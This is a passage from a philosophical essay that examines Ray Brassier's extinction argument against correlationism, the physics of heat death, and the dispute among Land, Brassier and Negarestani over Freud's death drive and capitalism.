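4. So thought is a perishable object among others, and has no special status as the condition on which every object depends.

Extinction here means the end of thought itself, not only the death of a species. Humans could later make the dinosaurs' extinction part of their account of the past, but no one will be left to do the same for the end of thought. Brassier writes, "Extinction turns thinking inside out, objectifying it as a perishable thing in the ..."

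That sentence is in Brassier's own words, but he uses Lyotard's for the second premise. He quotes the line from "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?" that once the sun has died "there will be no thought left to know" that it happened, and also the statement that "everything's dead already". In Lyotard's text both belong to HE, the speaker who wants to save thought by building it new hardware. HE makes the second statement conditionally, saying that everything is dead already *if* thought dies out with the sun, to describe what is at stake if the rescue fails. Brassier drops the condition because he thinks no rescue can succeed for ever.

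Brassier then claims, as Lyotard never did, that extinction is transcendental. In Kant's philosophy, transcendental conditions, such as space and time, make experience possible, and they are ideal, meaning that the mind supplies them. Brassier calls extinction "real yet not empirical" because it will happen but nobody will experience it. He calls it "transcendental yet not ideal" because it bears on what thought is from the start, although the mind does not supply it. On this view, extinction affects thought even before it happens.

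### Heat death and its date

If HE's engineers succeed, thought will leave the Earth and survive the sun, and the first premise will fail. Brassier therefore moves from solar death to heat death, the state in which energy is spread so evenly through the universe that nothing can use it. No spaceship could escape this. As Woodward notes, Brassier recognises that the universe approaches this state without reaching it and will go on expanding. His argument requires only that matter capable of supporting thought will disappear.

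Nietzsche had resisted the same prediction in the 1880s. In *How does one Cosmotheoretically Respond to the Heat Death of the Universe?*, White (2023) reconstructs an argument from Nietzsche's notebooks that if the universe could reach a final state, it would have done so by now, because an infinite time has already passed. Nietzsche inferred that everything must recur for ever. White replies that this makes the universe a perpetual-motion machine. Nietzsche's premise of an infinite past is also no longer supported, since cosmologists trace the present expansion back only 13.8 billion years.

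A more serious challenge came from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1979 that a civilisation could think for ever on a finite store of energy if it thought ever more slowly as the universe cooled. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in a 2000 paper, which Brassier relies on, that accelerating expansion prevents this, partly because space then never cools below a certain very low temperature. The first premise is therefore well supported, though not certain. Galaxy surveys in 2024 and 2025 hinted that whatever drives the acceleration may be weakening, and forecasts over such long periods depend on physics that nobody can test directly.

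The date needs correcting. Woodward reports it as "one trillion, trillion, trillion" years from now, writes this as 10¹⁷²⁸, and repeats both in the abstract of a later chapter. A trillion is 10¹², and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so a trillion trillion trillion is 10³⁶. Somebody probably multiplied the exponents instead, since 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728. The smaller number also fits the physics better. Stars will stop forming after about 10¹⁴ years, and some theories predict that protons, and with them ordinary matter, will decay on a scale of very roughly 10³⁶ years, though no experiment has seen a proton decay. The argument works with either number, because it requires only that thought end at some time.

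The argument does, however, depend on a fact about the universe. Brassier complains that Meillassoux relies on the contingent fact that the Earth came before thinkers, but it is equally contingent that the universe will outlast them. Brassier replies that extinction is a philosophical concept, not a scientific one, and concerns what follows for our idea of thought if we accept the scientific account of its physical conditions. The blog post *brassiers nihilism concepts and objects* (2011), which prints an email from Brassier, suggests that extinction is necessary and yet something we had to discover. There may be such truths. For example, we discovered that gold has 79 protons, and arguably nothing with a different number could be gold. But heat death is not a truth of this kind, because a universe that expanded differently might have kept its thinkers for ever.

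Brassier could drop the prediction of extinction and claim only that thought depends on physical conditions that can fail. This claim would be much safer, and general anaesthesia is enough evidence for it. He would then need cosmology only to answer someone who said that other people's thought continues whenever one person's stops.

### Predicting the end and dating the beginning

The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is doubtful. A geologist can use the formula that dates the crystal to predict its future decay as well. The same measurement shows that the crystal is 4.56 billion years old and that half its remaining uranium will decay over the next 4.47 billion years. If a correlationist can say that *for us* the Earth formed long ago, it is unclear why they can't also say that *for us* thought will end.

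Brassier answers that the two cases differ because thinkers appeared after the Earth formed and made its formation part of their own past, but nobody will be there after extinction to do the same. Woodward reports Brassier's claim that extinction, unlike the distant past, doesn't fit into chronology at all. This claim is hard to accept because Brassier also tells us how many years away extinction is.

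There is a better defence of the difference, but it still leaves the future no harder for a correlationist than the past. A correlationist dealt with the rock on the Moon by imagining a witness. We can imagine a witness to the Earth's formation too, but not to the end of all thought, because the witness would be thinking. This seems to give Brassier the case he wants, in which even an imaginary observer is impossible. But he is now comparing a physical event with the absence of all thinkers. The Earth's formation should be compared with a physical event after extinction, such as the further cooling of a burnt-out star, and we can easily imagine a witness to that. We cannot imagine a witness to the absence of all thinkers, whether in the far future or the distant past.

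One can still ask Meillassoux's question in the future tense: will the dead stars go on cooling after the last thinker has gone, yes or no? The natural answer is yes, and adding "for us" is as awkward for a correlationist here as it was in the case of the Earth. Brassier's argument is therefore about as strong as Meillassoux's, which he set out to improve on.

### Can a condition of thought perish?

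Even if Brassier has established that thought is perishable, it does not follow that thought has no special status, because a condition does not have to be permanent. Latin grammar still determines which Latin sentences are well formed, even though Latin has no native speakers left. Kant claimed that anything we can know must conform to the way minds like ours know things. That could hold for just as long as such minds exist, and Kant never claimed that human minds would last for ever.

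Brassier's reply depends on which correlationist he is addressing. His main targets are phenomenologists, who think the condition of all knowledge is something concrete. For Edmund Husserl it is consciousness directed at the world, for Martin Heidegger human existence in the world, and for Michel Henry a living being's feeling of itself. In the email, Brassier calls extinction a trauma for phenomenology because it undermines any philosophy that treats human experience as the basic phenomenon. Since phenomenologists identify the condition of knowledge with somebody's actual life, they can't treat it as a set of rules, like a grammar, and anything that can end a life can end it too.

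This is a difficulty for correlationists, but it is less damaging than Brassier hopes. Heidegger accepted that human existence is finite, and wrote in *Being and Time* (1927) that there is truth only as long as there are beings like us. He would not have been surprised that such beings will one day die out. He would dispute whether anything is true of the stars after that, and Brassier can only respond by asking again whether they go on cooling.

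White finds a different fault in the fourth step. He asks how something that does not exist can be a condition of anything, and suggests that Brassier thinks about death but never about dying. Entropy, unlike heat death, is at work now. A brain runs on food and sheds heat, so every thought uses up a little of the usable energy that makes thinking possible. White would therefore make entropy the condition of thought and treat heat death as what Kant called an Idea of reason, a point we never reach in experience but use to orient our enquiries. Making entropy the condition is an improvement, because entropy is measurable and does both sustain thought and wear it out. Treating heat death as an Idea is less convincing, because an event is not a guiding fiction just because nobody will be there to see it. Kant's Ideas guide us *as if* they described something, whereas physicists expect heat death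 to happen, and White himself regards it as certain as far as we know.

### Mortal or already dead?

"Everything is dead already" is the most memorable part of the argument and, taken literally, the easiest to refute. A candle that will burn out at midnight still gives light at ten. Likewise, someone who says that thought is dead now because it will end has confused being mortal with being dead.

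Brassier means something less literal. In his account, extinction cancels the future in which we might have come to terms with it, and so, he argues, it acts backwards on everything we plan. We cannot prepare for it in the way Heidegger thought each of us can face our own death and live differently as a result, nor can it serve as the starting point for a later history. On this reading, it is already true that thought is among the things that perish. That is defensible, but medicine gives us enough reason to believe it without any appeal to the death of the sun. Brassier needs the stronger reading to make extinction alarming, but his claim is true only on the weaker one.

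Brassier might reply that the alarm is itself a discovery, since most philosophers write as though thought will never end. In the last chapter, he draws on Freud to describe philosophy as an attempt to come to terms with extinction as a kind of trauma. Even if he is right, this is a claim about philosophers' motives, and it cannot supply the missing step from "will end" to "has ended".

### What knowledge leaves out

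Woodward raises an objection on Lyotard's behalf that would stand even if all four steps were sound. Lyotard held that there are several kinds of judgment, and that we cannot measure ethical or aesthetic judgments by the standards of knowledge. Brassier recognises only one kind, the will to know. He infers from the universe's indifference to us that the values we find in it are a comfort we should give up. Lyotard would accept that the universe is indifferent but reject the inference. Knowing when the sun will fail does not settle whether we should keep a promise before then. Woodward proposes that we think about meaning and existence together without reducing either to the other. This is more an attitude than a method, and he gives few examples of how to apply it.

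Brassier gives an answer of sorts in an undated interview by Marshall, *nihil unbound*. He considers the old paradox that if nothing matters, it doesn't matter that nothing matters, so we can carry on as before. He replies that knowing nothing matters is still important because "it makes a difference to thinking". He adds that our interest in staying alive should not decide whether we judge life worth living. Both points are reasonable, but they support Woodward's position. The claim that we ought to prefer a true belief to a comforting one is a value judgment, and Brassier did not get it from cosmology. If that value survives the discovery that the universe is indifferent, others may too.

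### Brassier's later verdict

Brassier has since become one of the book's harshest critics. In the email of December 2011 he wrote that it equivocates "in a dangerous and misleading fashion" between the logical and the ontological, that is, between relations among concepts and facts about what exists. For example, the third step of the argument equivocates between the fact that thinkers will one day cease to exist and the conceptual truth that nobody can think without thinking. This is why the argument seems to prove more than Meillassoux's. Brassier also admitted that the book does not properly justify what it says about extinction, either in its attack on other philosophers or in its positive claims.

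Brassier told Niemoczynski (2012), in *Interview with Ray Brassier*, "I regard the book as a botched job." He said its main weakness was that he had denied that nature has purposes and that consciousness is the basis of thought, but had offered no other account of thought and meaning. He has since found one in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. For Sellars, to think is to connect concepts according to rules of inference, and to call someone a thinker is to hold them answerable for their reasons. These rules govern the behaviour of language-using animals, but a physical description of that behaviour would leave out what makes an inference correct. Brassier accepts that this commits him to "a qualified version of anthropocentrism". He also in effect concedes part of Woodward's objection, since he now holds that a description of the facts cannot replace the rules by which we judge. He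 told Marshall that he had supported eliminating the everyday understanding of the mind only because he had missed this distinction.

Brassier still defends the aim of the extinction argument, which was to separate understanding the world from finding it meaningful. He now thinks he needs Hegel to achieve it, particularly his idea of a negation that replaces the concept it rejects with a better one. His view of correlationism has changed more. He told Marshall that he accepts it as a doctrine about knowledge, namely that we cannot know objects without concepts. He even regards it as a condition of realism, because we need concepts to argue about what is real. But he rejects the sceptical conclusion that we can therefore never know whether objects are as our concepts present them.

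Brassier rejects that conclusion with an argument that does not depend on extinction. The Australian philosopher David Stove described a bad argument, now known as Stove's Gem, that moves from the trivial premise that we can think of things only by thinking of them to the large claim that we cannot think of things as they are in themselves. When we think about the stone on the ocean floor, our thought depends on us, but nothing follows about whether the stone does. If Brassier is right, the sceptic's inference is invalid regardless of what happens to the sun.

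## Freud's death drive and the dispute over capital between Land, Brassier and Negarestani

In Freud's *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1922), first published in German in 1920, the death drive is the tendency of living things to return to the inorganic state from which they came. Land used this hypothesis to explain what capital does. Brassier later used it to explain why we think, and his suggestion that philosophers respond to extinction as a trauma rests on it. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani then argued that both had left out the part of Freud's account that counted against them.

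### Repetition and the outer layer

Freud had assumed that the mind tries to reduce tension, and that we feel pleasure when tension falls. Some observations didn't fit. People who had survived war or railway accidents repeatedly dreamed of the disaster. Patients in analysis re-enacted painful episodes of childhood that had never given them any pleasure. Freud's young grandson had a game of throwing his toys out of sight with a long "o-o-o", which Freud took for the German word for "gone". Freud suggested that the boy mastered his mother's departures by staging them himself.

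To explain how repetition could master trauma, Freud imagined the simplest possible organism, surrounded by stimuli strong enough to kill it. Its outermost layer dies and then shields the rest. A trauma occurs when excitation breaks through this shield, and the mind has to "bind" the excitation, or bring it under control, before it can go back to seeking pleasure. Freud thought that people are most at risk when they are unprepared, because anxiety keeps the defences ready. He saw the survivor's dreams as a belated attempt to produce the anxiety that was missing.

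Freud inferred from this clinical idea that drives in general aim to restore an earlier state. Because lifeless matter came before living matter, he concluded that their ultimate aim is death. On this view, organisms defend themselves only to reach death by their own route, as when an antelope escapes a lion and later dies of old age. Freud also proposed an opposing drive, Eros, which joins living substance into ever larger units.

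The larger step is weak. A survivor who dreams of a train crash returns to the crash, not to the calm before life existed, and the dream raises tension instead of lowering it. Natural selection explains why antelopes avoid lions without any drive towards death, since those that do so leave more offspring. Freud discussed a biologist's culture of single-celled organisms that had kept dividing for 3,029 generations without ageing. He answered that the drive might be at work in them but hidden, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against it. He did, however, call the whole theory speculation.

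### Land's river

Freud was undecided about whether the mind tries to reduce tension as far as possible or only to keep it constant. *Compositional Mutations*, a blog post on Land, quotes Land's remarks on this ambivalence from *The Thirst for Annihilation*. The choice matters because a system that keeps its tension constant preserves itself, whereas one that reduces it to zero ceases to exist. Land chose reduction to zero. In "Making It with Death" (1993) he defined the death drive as "a hydraulic tendency to the dissipation of intensities" and compared desire to a river's search for the sea. On this view the drive doesn't require a wish to die. It resembles water running downhill, which forms eddies and meanders on the way.

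Capital carries this tendency into society by dissolving customs, families and nations, and eventually human beings. Mackay and Brassier (2011) explain in their *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena* that Land regards death as both a working part of capitalism and its motor, so there is no point in waiting for capitalism to die. Deleuze and Guattari had connected the death drive with Nazism, which they thought had a suicidal impulse. Land replied that Nazism made self-preservation a principle and defended tradition against everything that might dissolve it. His account fits Nazi ideas about race and nation better than it fits Hitler's order in March 1945 to destroy Germany's own infrastructure.

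Land's capital seems to break down order, whereas Lyotard's builds it. In Freud's terms, Lyotard's fable gives capital the role of Eros, and Land gives it the role of the death drive. The two accounts are physically compatible, because an open system builds order inside itself by creating more disorder outside. In a data centre, for example, writing a terabyte of data lowers the entropy of the storage by at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ J/K, while every 1,000 joules of electricity that leave the building as heat, at about 300 K, carry away 3.3 J/K of entropy.

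In Lyotard's account, the system sheds heat so that it can grow, while Land treats shedding heat as the purpose of growth. Physics supports neither view, since it doesn't attribute purposes to physical processes, but Land's also has a problem of scale. Human beings use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs some 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and radiates it back to space as heat regardless of economic activity, so bare rock would serve the purpose Land describes nearly as well as capitalism does.

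### Geotrauma

In the CCRU years, Land extended Freud's idea of trauma to the whole planet, calling this "geotraumatics". About 4.5 billion years ago the Earth formed and its iron separated into a hot core, which Land called Cthelll. He treated this as the first trauma, and everything organised since then, from cells to the human voice, as its scar. Mackay and Brassier mention his claim that lower back pain expresses this trauma. The ordinary explanation is that we walk upright on a spine that evolved in four-legged animals. Our bodies do carry marks of their history, but Land's theory also attributes pain to rocks, which cannot feel it. The Earth's heat is also still escaping, at about 47 trillion watts, rather than staying locked in.

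Geotrauma also undermines Land's case for capitalism. Mackay and Brassier ask why, if all matter is trapped in fixed structures, capitalism alone should have the power to release it. This objection is more damaging than any appeal to geology because it relies only on Land's own claims. It may also help explain his later career. Once he had given up hope of escaping cosmic structure, he had only ordinary capitalism left to admire, and by 2010 he was writing a guidebook to the Shanghai World Expo. His editors doubt that this betrayed his earlier work, which had always treated writing only as a means of intensifying the process.

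### Binding a catastrophe that has not happened

Brassier keeps Freud's account of trauma but drops capital. Tuomas (2023), in *Mirties varos teorija kaip spekuliatyviosios filosofijos modelis*, a Lithuanian article on the speculative uses of the death drive, traces Brassier's version to the 2003 essay on solar catastrophe. Brassier starts from the idea that an organism becomes an individual only when a layer of it dies and separates an inside from an outside. The organism did not yet exist to experience this death, so it cannot remember it and can only repeat it. Brassier thinks we cannot experience extinction either, and that our will to know is an attempt to bind it. This is why he calls philosophy "the organon of extinction", an organon being an instrument of thought.

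Freud's death drive led only from living to lifeless matter. Brassier extends it to matter itself, which he expects to disintegrate too. He told Marshall that he meant this as an analogy, in which cosmology cancels the difference between matter and void just as Freud cancels the difference between life and death. He was not claiming that a biological drive and dark energy are the same force.

Tuomas notices that 4.5 billion years is both the rough age of the Earth and Lyotard's estimate of the time left to the sun, so Brassier has in effect moved Land's trauma from the past to the future. This creates a difficulty because the trauma Freud described left something behind, a shield in the organism and nightmares in the patient, while extinction hasn't happened yet and so has left nothing. Knowledge of extinction could have effects now, but it cannot be what started philosophy, because physicists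 first predicted heat death in the 1850s, more than two thousand years after philosophy began. The trauma victims Freud described also suffered because they had no warning, whereas we have had plenty of warning about extinction.

Brassier could reply that no warning prepares a mind for an event at which it won't be present. That is true, but such an event can't injure the mind either. His use of Freud works better as a description of what it is like to learn that the universe won't support us forever than as an explanation of why people think, which has little evidence behind it.

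### Brassier's case against Land

Brassier gave his main criticism of Land in a talk at Goldsmiths, University of London, in September 2010. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) calls the event the first public one on accelerationism. Brassier admired Land's essays, especially for their idea of a negativity that concepts do not produce. His objection begins with Land's claim that representation, our picturing of how things are, is an illusion produced by deeper material processes. Le quotes Brassier asking how, in that case, Land can tell us anything about those processes. Deleuze could answer that we have some direct intuition of reality, an idea he took from Henri Bergson, but Land had removed Bergson from the theory without replacing him.

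Land tried to escape the problem by asking whether a theory intensifies the process it describes, instead of whether it is true. This only postpones the problem, because we can't tell whether a process has intensified without describing it before and after. Land could say more modestly that material processes produced our thoughts and that some of our thoughts are accurate anyway, just as natural selection produced eyes that mostly see what is there. But then representation wouldn't be an illusion, and he would lose his reason for preferring intensification to argument. Brassier clearly wins on this point, but that doesn't refute Land's forecasts about machines, which don't require a special theory of knowledge.

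Brassier then turns to practice. Land's followers are supposed to speed up a process that will take all choice away from them, so Brassier asks "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because a patient who consents to a general anaesthetic wills exactly that for an hour or two. But the patient leaves the operation to a surgeon, while accelerationists have no one to take over and must keep judging which policies speed things up for as long as they have a programme. Xenogothic makes the related point that if capital is driving us, we cannot also have a foot on the accelerator.

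Accelerationists might answer that they are only using capitalists for inhuman ends. Brassier thinks that in practice they soon end up serving whatever ends capitalists already have. The guide to the Shanghai Expo is a fair example. In a 2009 interview with Bram Ieven, which Le also quotes, Brassier adds that global capitalism still depends on the "banal personal and psychological traits" of traders, managers, workers and shoppers.

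Capitalism does depend on these people, but that doesn't mean it does what they want. In a bank run, each depositor tries to protect their savings, and together they destroy the bank. Brassier probably wouldn't say that a thought must resemble the neurons it depends on, and Land can likewise argue that capital need not resemble the people it depends on. Like Ansell Pearson's objection, this one weakens Land's account of capital today more than his forecast of what it will become.

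### Negarestani: dying within one's means

Negarestani's *Drafting the Inhuman* (2011) criticizes Land on different grounds. Land makes capitalism look useful, because it serves human desires, and inevitable, because it will dissolve the humans who have them. Negarestani thinks this account promotes capitalism very effectively, because if the dissolving power of capital coincides with the extinction that science predicts, anyone who resists capitalism seems to be resisting the universe.

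Negarestani separates three elements in Freud's hypothesis:

- Organisms came from lifeless matter and have to return to it.
- They return by detours, which make up their lives.
- They can take only the detours they can afford.

Negarestani argues that Brassier relies on the necessity of return, and Land mainly on the detours, which people can join in and speed up. He thinks both ignore affordability, a concept he draws from Freud's remark that "the organism wishes to die only in its own fashion". A body can use up its resources only in ways that its structure allows, and it defends itself against every other kind of dissolution. Negarestani calls this regime "necrocracy". He means that the way an organism can die limits the ways in which it can live, not that living things are secretly dead already. An organism can change its way of life as often as it likes without changing its path to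 death.

Negarestani then applies this to capitalism, which offers an endless choice of lifestyles but allows only one route to dissolution. Capitalism turns opposition into another lifestyle for sale. The whirlwind that Land admired is therefore the human organism's own way of dissolving, on a planetary scale. Negarestani argues that if capitalism were really alien to human limits, humans would have fought it off, as an organism fights off a death imposed from outside.

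Land had already objected to the idea that an organism follows its own path to death. In "Machinic Desire" he called it a "security hallucination" because it treats death as something we can own and arrange to suit ourselves. Negarestani answers that organisms take an affordable path because they cannot bargain with death. If death made no allowance for their limits, they would never have had time to live. This is a good reply, since the river in Land's own account also has to follow the shape of its bed.

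The argument that humans would have fought capitalism off is much weaker. Freud was describing what organisms aim at, and they often fail to achieve it. Many animals die of infection or are killed by predators. A parasite may also live in its host for years, doing harm the host can withstand, and then kill it. That we have put up with capitalism so far shows only that we have been able to withstand it so far, which Land could accept. "We" is also a problem, because humanity has no single metabolism, and a shareholder can survive things that kill a miner. But Negarestani does establish that dissolving more, or faster, is not in itself less human, so Land needs some other reason to call capital inhuman.

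Negarestani accepts that Brassier's cosmic version of the death drive takes away life's privileges, and with them the hope that speeding up capitalism will bring us closer to the truth. But he objects that it leaves capitalism untouched and gives no reason to stop taking part in it. He is right, although a theory of the end of the universe was unlikely to give such a reason. He also argues that the truth of extinction reaches us only in terms that the human organism can accommodate, so it cannot free thought as Brassier hopes. The same argument would apply to the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, which we also learn through human instruments and concepts, though the distance itself does not depend on them. Here Negarestani comes close to the correlationism that he and Brassier both want to escape.

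### The Insider and the sun

In the last part of the essay, Negarestani looks for an alternative to both affirming capitalism and resisting it from a wholly external position. He rejects external resistance because he thinks capitalism grows by absorbing whatever confronts it from outside. He wants a negative force that enters the system on terms it can accommodate, but that it can then neither digest nor expel. He calls this the Insider, and he redefines the Inhuman as the possibility of meeting dissolution in ways that do not belong to the human organism's own economy.

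Negarestani traces the narrowness of our present way of dealing with the outside to the sun. Freud had said that the history of the Earth and its relation to the sun must have shaped the development of organisms. Nearly everything on Earth lives on sunlight, and the sun gives out far more energy than any living thing can take in. Negarestani thinks this has led us to picture the outside only as a single overwhelming power, which we can deal with only in amounts we can tolerate. Extinction, as Brassier describes it, fits the same picture, and so would the light of another star. Lyotard's HE, who wants to rebuild thought so that it can run anywhere in the cosmos, would therefore keep this way of thinking even after escaping the sun.

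Negarestani ends by asking how thought could break with the sun, but does not answer. He also gives no example of the Insider, so we cannot tell how it would differ from the forms of opposition that he says capitalism turns into products. Tuomas reads Land, Brassier and Negarestani as increasingly radical, with Land thinking from the Earth, Brassier from the sun and Negarestani from the cosmos. This reading fits Brassier's 2003 essay better than *Nihil Unbound*, where Brassier already goes beyond the sun to the end of matter.

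### Le's comparison and his rejoinder

Le contrasts Land and Brassier by the kind of extinction each has in mind. Land's is near and of our own making, so it calls for a politics, while Brassier's is remote and no politics could bring it about or prevent it. Mark Fisher, from the CCRU's circle, drew the contrast differently. In *Practical Eliminativism*, he describes Land as being on an impossible quest to experience death. Le cites him as saying that Brassier gave up the quest and made extinction a problem for thought.

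Both contrasts are useful, but they can hide how different the two events are. Land expects human beings to disappear and machines to go on thinking better than we ever did. Brassier uses "extinction" to mean the end of all thought, including that of machines, so it would still lie ahead even if Land's forecast fully came true.

Le ends with what he calls a Landian rejoinder to Brassier, which he builds from Fisher and Negarestani. Even if Brassier is right that capitalism is entirely human, capital still determines much of what scientists can do, so anyone who wants science to free us from our illusions must also fight capitalism. This demand is reasonable but not very Landian, because it accepts Brassier's criticism of Land and requires defeating the system Land wanted to accelerate. It is also least persuasive for the science Brassier relies on, since no one has profited so far from the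 prediction of heat death. Astronomers discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe in 1998 largely with public money.

Brassier was less indifferent to politics than the rejoinder suggests. Le writes in his notes that Brassier had opposed capitalism since his dissertation, although in a 2004 essay he considered Land's idea that science depends on the accumulation of capital. In 2014 Brassier defended what he called Prometheanism, the view that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to what we can achieve or how far we can transform ourselves. Le wonders whether this was an answer to criticisms like Negarestani's, but finds that Brassier still says more about understanding the world than about changing it. Prometheanism is also an odd position for Brassier to take after *Nihil Unbound*, since heat death is a fixed limit, though it is too far off to interfere with a political programme.
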